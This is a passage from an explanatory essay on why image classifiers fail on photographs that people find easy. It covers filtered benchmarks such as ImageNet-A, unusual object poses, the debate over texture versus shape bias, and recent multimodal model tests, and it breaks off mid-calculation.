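Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, got a similar result without anyone marking the objects. Enlarging each photograph and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the objects tend to be in the middle. They also tried many zoom levels and positions, and counted a photograph as solved if the classifier labelled any version correctly. With the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of the photographs, whereas 36 random guesses among 200 labels would solve 18%.

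They also tried up to 324 versions, but that result means little on ImageNet-A because 324 guesses are enough to try every label. Even the 36-version accuracy couldn't be achieved in practice, since someone has to know the answer to pick the right version. It does suggest that ResNet-50 can often recognise the object once the picture is framed well, and that much of its difficulty is in finding the object.

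Framing doesn't explain everything. With a human-drawn box around the object, ResNet-50 still got three-quarters of the photographs wrong.

### Can people identify them?

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) and other later papers give a human accuracy of about 90% on ImageNet-A. The figure comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who estimated it for their own graduate students. They describe no experiment behind the estimate, and the students had memorised the class list, so it's a weak basis for comparing models with people in general.

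Li and colleagues tested human accuracy directly, though with few people and on a harder set. They took the cropped photographs, discarded those that ResNet-50 could now recognise and those with very small objects, and restored some background. Four people studied 600 training photographs, but two failed to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and dropped out. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of the difficult photographs, while the best network tested scored 49.57% on the full set of 3,286.

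At least one of the two people was right on 92% of the photographs, so few were beyond recognition. But each person alone got more than a fifth wrong, even though they could consult the training pictures. Most of the photographs are therefore easy for humans, but not all.

A few of the labels are wrong. While drawing the boxes, Li and colleagues' volunteers found a photograph labelled "ambulance" with no ambulance in it and one labelled "cucumber" that showed a pair of eyeshades. They removed 127 photographs, or 1.7%, for containing several classes or for being unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label.

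### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

ImageNet-A shows that hard photographs exist, but researchers can't use a filtered set to measure how common they are. For that, they need pictures chosen without looking at any model's answers.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. The aim was to stop models from identifying an object by its usual surroundings. *ObjectNet* reports that classifiers did 40–45% worse on these photographs than on other tests. In a study by Mayo and colleagues, viewers given ten seconds per image named almost everything in a sample drawn partly from these photographs.

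*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset contains only indoor objects that many people own and can move around. Taesiri and colleagues add that background clutter is a major cause of mistakes on it, so odd angles are not the only reason for poor scores.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, with no background but a plain colour. Inception v3 labelled 83.23% of the renders correctly when the objects were in common poses. When the researchers chose the rotation, position and distance at random, median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network had labelled correctly could be enough to change the label.

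Inception v3 made many of these errors with high confidence. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that it had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and tested two other CNNs on them. ResNet-50 got 99.4% of them wrong and AlexNet 99.9%, though usually with a different wrong label from Inception's. Across all the poses, though, Inception's errors usually had low confidence, typically 21%, compared with 41% when it was right.

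The 3% figure is also hard to interpret because Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how many of the renders people could name. People would probably have failed to name some of the other 97% too, since random positions include objects so far away that they cover few pixels and others so close that they overflow the frame.

Adding misclassified poses to AlexNet's training reduced its error rate to 6.7% on the objects it had trained with, but the rate was still 89.2% on different objects from the same classes. Training on one overturned fire truck, for example, did little to help it recognize others.

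*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* supplied the missing human data. The researchers rendered 51 objects upright and in odd rotations, with less drastic changes in distance. They asked viewers to choose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. The results for the rotated objects were as follows.

| Viewer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.9% |
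| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

The five networks averaged 99.6% on the upright versions, so the rotation caused nearly all of their mistakes. One of them had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images but scored only 70.1% on the rotated ones.

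Hurried people did about as badly as the networks. The researchers suggest that odd poses need extra processing in the brain, perhaps signals passing back and forth between visual areas, and that the mask shown after 40 milliseconds interrupts it. A standard classifier makes a single pass through its layers, so it can't process the image further. This explanation is plausible, but given Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, the problem shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit of artificial networks.

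The researchers also filtered these images, using another network, EfficientNet-L2, to select the poses. It had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. The five test networks scored 80.0% on the rotations EfficientNet-L2 had recognised and 54.2% on those it hadn't, while people with unlimited time did equally well on both. The gap between people and networks is therefore real, but it would have been smaller if the rotations had been chosen at random.

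In an earlier study, EfficientNet-L2 failed on only 14.5% of random rotations, compared with 97% for Inception v3 in Alcorn and colleagues' test. The two tests aren't equivalent, since Alcorn and colleagues also moved the objects around. But EfficientNet-L2 was also a larger network trained on 300 million more images, so the tests probably don't account for the whole difference.

### From 2% to 92.6%

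Early attempts to raise scores on ImageNet-A mostly failed. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%, and training on pictures with altered textures raised it by only 0.13 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried varying the training pictures, and their best technique, pasting parts of one photograph into another, reached 7.3%. Training on about ten times as much labelled data raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%.

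Better designs helped more, and combining large models with captioned pictures from the web helped most. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contrastive model from Meta whose largest version has about 2 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The scores for the contrastive models in this table are zero-shot, meaning the models had no training on ImageNet's labels.

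| Model | Training images | ImageNet-A accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1.77% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.05% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a ViT | ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned web images | 71.28% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| SigLIP2-B/16 (small) | Captioned web images | 55.0% | Bolya and colleagues |
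| SigLIP2-g-opt | Captioned web images | 90.5% | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder G | Captioned web images | 92.6% | Bolya and colleagues |

Better training methods also explain part of the improvement. Bolya and colleagues used the same 2.3 billion captioned images and the same amount of computation while changing the training method one step at a time. Finishing the training on higher-resolution pictures raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet, but by an average of 1.4 points over six tests that included ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. That fits the cropping experiments, since a small object covers more pixels at higher resolution. Heavier random cropping and brightness changes during training added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

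In 2026, Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models and found the SigLIP2 family the most robust overall. CLIP models with adversarial training scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, well below ordinary CLIP. As with ResNet-50, training against computed perturbations made mistakes on natural images more common, which is a good reason to treat the two problems separately.

### Is the problem solved?

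The largest encoders classify most of these particular photographs correctly. The score of 92.6% is slightly above the estimated score for Hendrycks and colleagues' students, though that comparison may not mean much. Whether the underlying problem is solved depends on what a filtered test measures, what the models saw in training, and which model a person is using.

Filtering against ResNet-50 exaggerates how often ResNet-50 fails, because it throws away everything that network got right. It has the opposite effect for later models. Call the network used for filtering $A$ and a second network $B$. On the pictures that $A$ gets wrong,

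$$\text{accuracy of } B = 1 - P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong})$$

Suppose networks $A$ and $B$ are each right on 90% of unfiltered pictures, and the filtered set contains only pictures that $A$ gets wrong. $B$ will score 90% on the filtered set if the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, and zero if they make exactly the same mistakes. Since the networks are equally good in both cases, the filtered score mostly reflects how far $B$ shares $A$'s weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses can do very well on ImageNet-A because nobody searched for the photographs it gets wrong.

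Taesiri and colleagues used a newer model as the filter. They kept the images from existing ImageNet-style test sets that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 zoom settings. After removing many doubtful labels, they had 10,980 images, which they called ImageNet-Hard. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 1.86% on it in the standard test. AlexNet, the oldest network they tried, is a weaker classifier but scored 7.34%, only because the images had been selected for CLIP's errors.

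The highest score on ImageNet-Hard was 39.00%, from an EfficientNet-L2 working at high resolution, which shows that a new search can still find images that good classifiers get wrong. The 61% error rate is not an estimate of how often they fail on naturally occurring pictures, because the set includes sketches and artificially degraded images, and Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong. They also didn't measure how many of the final images people can name.

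The second doubt concerns training data. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that images gathered from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A. The billions of captioned web pictures used to train a model may well include photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist that are identical or close to the test pictures, with captions naming the object. It is unclear how much this inflates the scores.

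I would expect it to account for some of the gain but not most of it, for two reasons.

Bolya and colleagues kept the training set fixed, so any overlap with the test pictures was the same before and after their improvements, although a better training method might also memorise more. The gains extend to ObjectNet, whose photographs people took specially for the test.

In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 scored 36.18% on ObjectNet, about 40 points below its ImageNet accuracy. For CLIP ViT-L/14 the gap was about 9 points. An intermediate version of Perception Encoder scored slightly higher on ObjectNet (85.8%) than on ImageNet (83.3%). The models choose among fewer labels on ObjectNet, which raises the scores of all three. Later training sets could also have included copies of the published photographs. Even so, nobody selected ObjectNet's photographs for having fooled an old network,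 so it is the best evidence here that the weakness was largely limited to older models.

The third doubt is that small models still make many of these errors. SigLIP2-B/16 came out in the same year as Perception Encoder and still gets 45% of ImageNet-A wrong. Small models fit on phones and cameras and cost less to run on large numbers of pictures. Someone who reads that "AI" has reached 92.6% and then installs a small classifier, or keeps using an old ResNet-50, gets little benefit from the best models' progress.

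### The mistakes that remain on ImageNet

Ordinary ImageNet photographs also show which errors remain, because nobody filtered them to defeat a network. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on about 20,000 of these photographs. The panel decided that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear, or the official label was wrong. The title refers to a photograph of dough about to become a bagel, which was officially labeled "dough" but which the model classified as "bagel".

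That left 378 real mistakes. In most of them, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14.3%, the picture showed something that isn't on ImageNet's list of labels, and the model gave the closest label, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla.

The panel rated 155 of the real mistakes, about 40%, as major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labelled a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. There was fewer than one major mistake for every hundred photographs examined. A second model with higher accuracy had a similar proportion of major mistakes among its errors.

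That second model was right on 98.6% of a sample of 1,000 photographs, compared with 97.4% for the best human labeller. The human did worse than the model mainly on animals and other living things, where the classes are hard to tell apart. On objects the human was still slightly more accurate, at 99.0% compared with 98.8%.

The reviewers also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes, as a test for later models. A newer model soon classified 42 of them correctly. The paper warns that any test set selected using existing models may become easy for later ones, as happened with ImageNet-A.

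Some of the wrong labels are in the training data. The reviewers found 797 photographs that appear in both ImageNet's training set and its test set, all labeled differently in the two sets. Often both labels are defensible.

For the stranger mistakes, they looked up the training pictures that the model treated as most similar. The model labelled one photograph a dishwasher although it showed no dishwasher, and eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. It labelled another photograph, of a hammer standing upright outdoors, a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

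## Do networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a network used. Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted, and found that CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture. Later researchers have disputed both the images and the scoring method.

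At the time, most researchers assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels and parts into whole cars. A few results didn't fit this view. CNNs did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its surface. BagNet, a kind of CNN, did surprisingly well on ImageNet, although it processes pictures in small patches and never relates distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline, it had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

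### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, car, clock and bottle. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, and the texture for "bottle" was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers used only pictures that all four CNNs in the experiment labelled correctly, so the results can't be due to a network failing to recognise the original object or texture.

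The researchers then used style transfer to merge an object photograph with a texture picture. This technique adjusts a new image until a CNN's responses at each position resemble its responses to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. It also makes the statistics of which filters respond together, averaged over the whole picture, resemble those of the texture picture. The researchers made five of these cue-conflict images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from the scoring the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

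Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's labels into the same categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". If an observer labels $n_s$ images by their shape and $n_t$ by their texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Images that get some third label don't enter the calculation.

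People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another CNN of the period. Shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a confidence of 63.9%. Its next two guesses were a kind of lemur and a black swan. The three guesses accounted for 99.9% of the probability, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every breed of cat.

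Other volunteers saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so people seem to find it very hard to disregard an object's shape.

### Training sets the bias

To test whether CNNs can use shape at all, Geirhos and colleagues built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur could be given the brushwork of any of these paintings, so its surface no longer helps to predict the label. The 9-pixel BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0% on these pictures, which confirms that little useful local texture was left. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%.

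This network classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both sets of images, then only on ordinary photographs, gave an accuracy of 76.7%.

The result could still mean that CNNs favour texture unless it is removed from the images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on cue-conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. With large letters made of small ones, such as a big H made of little S's, they learned to identify the large letter at least as easily as the small ones, even though both cues are letters and differ only in size.

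Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture bias to the way researchers prepare training images. In standard training, a network sees random crops, some covering only 8% of the photograph, enlarged to full size. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When the team used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise also raised the shape bias, because these changes make surface detail a less reliable guide. Combining them all with larger crops and longer training brought it to 62.2%. The starting network had labelled 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The final network labelled 38.3% by shape and 23.3% by texture, so it had become much better at naming shapes and worse at naming textures.

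However, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is useful on ImageNet, perhaps because many of the dog breeds have similar shapes and differ mainly in their coats. Training a network to score well there therefore does little to reduce its reliance on texture. Hermann and colleagues also recovered more information about shape from the later layers of an ImageNet CNN than its answers reflected, so the network represented some of the shape but made little use of it.

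They concluded that people and CNNs may differ here mostly because they have seen different images. Network design had a much smaller effect, and replacing convolutions with attention, which transformers use to relate image patches to each other, made no substantial difference in their tests.

### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The "texture" of a chair or a clock, for example, still contains recognisable contours of chairs or clocks. Texture also covers both the object and the background, so the picture contains much more texture than shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have reminded them to look for outlines.

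The objection about backgrounds has good support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from everything outside the object. Shape bias rose consistently without any change to the networks, by about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where their CNNs showed a weaker texture bias on texture-filled silhouettes against a white background.

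People also have trouble identifying the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human shape bias of 96% may therefore partly reflect textures that people could not identify. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks.

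### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often an observer recognises anything. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%, because the score leaves out the 90% of images where the network's answer fits neither cue. A network that identifies the shape in 80% of the images and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises each cue ten times as often.

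When CNNs can choose from all of ImageNet's labels, their top answer for a cue-conflict image usually matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues found that, on average, the CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, as in the benchmark, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias (the share of shape answers among those matching either shape or texture) is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set. The CNNs favour texture in both cases, but much less strongly when the labels are restricted.

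Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise when a network gets worse at using shape. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer digits, which saves memory but damages the network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. By the researchers' own measure, the networks had become worse at using both shape and texture.

Their measure, part of a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, scores shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten chosen for their distinctive shape (such as "hourglass") and ten for their distinctive texture (such as "brain coral"). Each image presents one cue in as pure a form as the researchers could manage. The score depends on the rank $r_i$ of the right label among all the network's labels for image $i$:

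$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label scores 1 divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 1/2. The network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities. For a standard ResNet-50 this was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The new images are clearer, and people agree much more about what they show. But the two benchmarks also measure different things. REFINED-BIAS tests whether a network can use a distinctive cue that appears alone. A network could do equally well on the shape and texture halves of that test and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict.

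### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy was left. Their photographs came from a similar set of 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves fairly large parts intact, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts as well.

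Twenty people chose from a list of written names instead of icons, with a "not clear" button for pictures they couldn't recognise. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
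| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet, a newer CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the squares doesn't change the texture inside them. If the standard ResNet-50 recognised objects by texture alone, it should have kept most of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, but it lost nearly three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. Style transfer carries over some of these forms along with the texture, which may be why they were treated as texture in the earlier experiment.

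The comparison between cues may be misleading because the researchers chose most of the photographs for how sure a ResNet-50 was of them. Such photographs probably contain more evidence than the network needs, so it can lose some and still answer correctly. Accuracy might fall more on ordinary photographs.

The 6 × 6 shuffle was also a harsher treatment than smoothing. By the researchers' own measurements, it left only 18% of the shape in a picture, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. This difference must account for part of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet.

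It is safer to compare people and networks under the same treatment. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by about 20%. That network depends on fine surface detail far more than people do, even if it depends on small shapes even more. The title's claim that CNNs "are not biased towards texture" and the older idea that texture is nearly all they use both go further than these results justify.

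Like Hermann and colleagues, Burgert and colleagues found that training affects which features a network relies on. ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle when trained with a modern recipe, with no change to its design. They also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs, where classes such as "field" have no particular outline, relied much more on texture.

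### Where newer models stand

On the original cue-conflict images, later models classify by shape much more often than the CNNs of the 2010s did. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was closer to people on this measure than any earlier model.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the images to multimodal models and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Most of the models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP, which many of them use to process images. GPT-4V was an exception, with an unexpectedly strong texture bias. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average shape bias hardly changed.

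When Gavrikov and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions to one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, its shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Pushing models towards texture was often easier than pushing them towards shape, the reverse of what Geirhos and colleagues found with people. At least some of a multimodal model's bias therefore comes from how it uses the information from its image encoder.

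Training on language seems to reduce texture bias, though the evidence is limited. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found that a CLIP model's strong initial texture bias weakened steadily over 65 rounds of training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary image networks shifted markedly towards shape, on a small set of cue-conflict images, when language guided their training. On REFINED-BIAS, open versions of CLIP showed a clear preference for shape. So did DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels or captions, so language can't be the only route to a shape preference.

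### Whole shapes

A network with a high shape bias doesn't necessarily use the shape of the whole object. It could answer "cat" because of one pointed ear. Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks use whole shapes with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator makes both pictures at once, adjusting the pieces until each arrangement looks right. A network can therefore distinguish the two animals only by how the pieces are arranged.

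The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so looking at small patches, or at the joins between pieces, isn't enough to do well. ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right, or about 17%.

Two vision transformers of the same size show how much training matters. One was trained on labelled pictures and the other, a SigLIP model, on captioned ones. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but the first got 17 of the anagram pairs right and the second got 56. The best models, all transformers trained on captions or without labels, came close to the human score.

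Doshi and colleagues also tested how a high-scoring DINOv2 model uses information from different parts of an image. Its score fell sharply when they let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with near neighbours, but changed little when they allowed exchange only between distant patches. The low-scoring transformer depended less on distant patches.

Stylised training, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias so much, had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which also raises shape bias. These methods seem to make networks ignore texture without teaching them to put an object together from its parts.

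*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method based on how children's sight develops. A newborn sees a blurred world with little colour and can't make out faint contrasts. Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of how these abilities improve up to the age of 25 and processed the training pictures to match. In a typical run, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life, so a network started with very poor pictures and ended with sharp ones.

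The strongest version of this training, on 1.5 million photographs, gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A milder version gave 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while the mildest gave 70% and raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. So shape bias can increase substantially without reducing accuracy, at least on this dataset.

Reducing contrast sensitivity mattered much more than blurring, which earlier researchers had mostly tried. In a smaller experiment, blur alone raised the shape bias only from 34% to 41%, while reducing contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 73%. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest contrasts in a picture mostly trace large structures and the faint ones mostly belong to textures, so a network that can't detect faint contrasts early on has to learn from the structures. Showing the same mixture of poor and good pictures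 in random order produced a weaker effect.

They also tested shapes hidden in scenes, such as a landscape whose parts line up to form an object. The strongest version of their network, trained on ImageNet, named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures. GPT-4o did so in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, even when told to look for it. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures scored 14.3% despite its high shape bias, which fits the anagram results. The new training improved recognition of whole shapes as well as the bias score, but 36.2% is still low.

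### Does texture cause confident errors?

A network that relies on texture should make confident mistakes when an object has the wrong texture, or when another object's texture fills the background. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) claims to have found such mistakes in real photographs.

They first gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "fluffy" and "honeycombed". It labelled more than 25,000 of them as objects with over 96% confidence. Many of the labels make sense, such as "waffle iron" for a waffled surface. But a texture with no object in it can make the network nearly certain, as a few scattered pixels did in the work of Carter and colleagues.

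Hoak and colleagues then looked for the textures in photographs. They recorded which objects the network tended to predict for each texture, and assigned each photograph the texture whose predictions were most similar to the network's output for that photograph. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate when the assigned texture was the usual one for the object's class. Their confidence was up to 40 points higher when the texture was the usual one for the class they predicted.

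ImageNet-A is a set of photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. More than 90% of them had a texture that didn't match their true class, and in up to 60%, the texture matched the class the network had wrongly predicted rather than the true one. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The method can't support that conclusion because it infers a photograph's texture from the network's own output. If the network labels a photograph of a bird "honeycomb", its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method identifies a honeycombed texture whether or not the photograph contains one. ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly all of ImageNet-A, so by this method most of the photographs would fail to match their true class even if texture had nothing to do with the errors.

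Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten students chose which of four textures best matched each photograph, and they agreed with the method in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. This shows that the assigned textures are often present. But the students judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which the network classifies correctly, so the result may not hold for the photographs it misclassifies. Some of the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 labels "honeycomb" do have strikingly similar surfaces, so texture plausibly causes some of the errors, though it is unknown how many.

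The cue-conflict experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the surface themselves. It shows that texture can produce a wrong label in an artificial image whose background is also covered in the texture. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because the shape-bias score counts labels regardless of how confident the network is. In the elephant-skin example, the network was less confident about the cat-shaped image (63.9%) than about the elephant skin by itself (81.4%), so the conflicting shape may have lowered its confidence.

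If texture were the main cause, raising a network's shape bias should remove many of the errors. Raising it does help with distorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet was more accurate than the standard one under noise, reduced contrast and most other distortions they tried, though not under blur. Lu and colleagues' networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones under severe noise, blur and bad weather.

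These gains may not come from the shape bias itself. On another set of 15 kinds of corruption, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures did no better overall than the standard one. It improved when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on stylised and ordinary pictures together, which suggests that much of the improvement came from variety in the training pictures. Doshi and colleagues found that the anagram score correlated more strongly with resistance to noise than shape bias did (0.81 versus 0.62). The difference was larger for the tendency to classify by the object instead of the background (0.76 versus 0.32). The models differ in many other ways, including how much data they trained on, so these correlations don't show that seeing whole shapes is the cause either.

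Raising a network's shape bias has helped very little on unaltered photographs. Training on altered textures and adversarial training both raise it, but neither meaningfully improved ResNet-50's performance on ImageNet-A. The large models that do well on ImageNet-A differ from ResNet-50 in much more than shape bias.

These results all measure accuracy, but a network could make fewer mistakes and still be just as confident in the ones that remain. A direct test would take photographs that a network confidently mislabels, change the texture but not the shape, and check whether the network becomes less confident in the wrong label. The closest test so far is the recoloured "banana" photograph of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it is a single picture and changes colour instead of texture.

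## Do today's multimodal models still fail on images people find easy?

People now ask multimodal models to do much more than name objects. For example, they ask them to count the mugs on a table, work out which cable runs to which socket, or judge whether a car will fit into a space. The best models of late 2026 get most simple questions like these right, but they still make some mistakes that few people would, and those mistakes follow patterns.

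### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer with common sense or a careful look. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image and the other 228 are text only.

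The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four separate attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of individual answers and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

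Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. So, as with ImageNet-A, the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. But this filter was far milder than ImageNet-A's, because one wrong answer in 20 was enough to keep a question.

People made mistakes on these questions too. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. So the best models were more accurate on one attempt than the average rater. Comparing the raters' 90.8% with the models' 85.8% would be unfair, because a person who had to give 16 right answers in a row would probably make a mistake too.

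The two scores together show something about how the mistakes are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, with a 97.8% chance of a right answer each time, it would pass

$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

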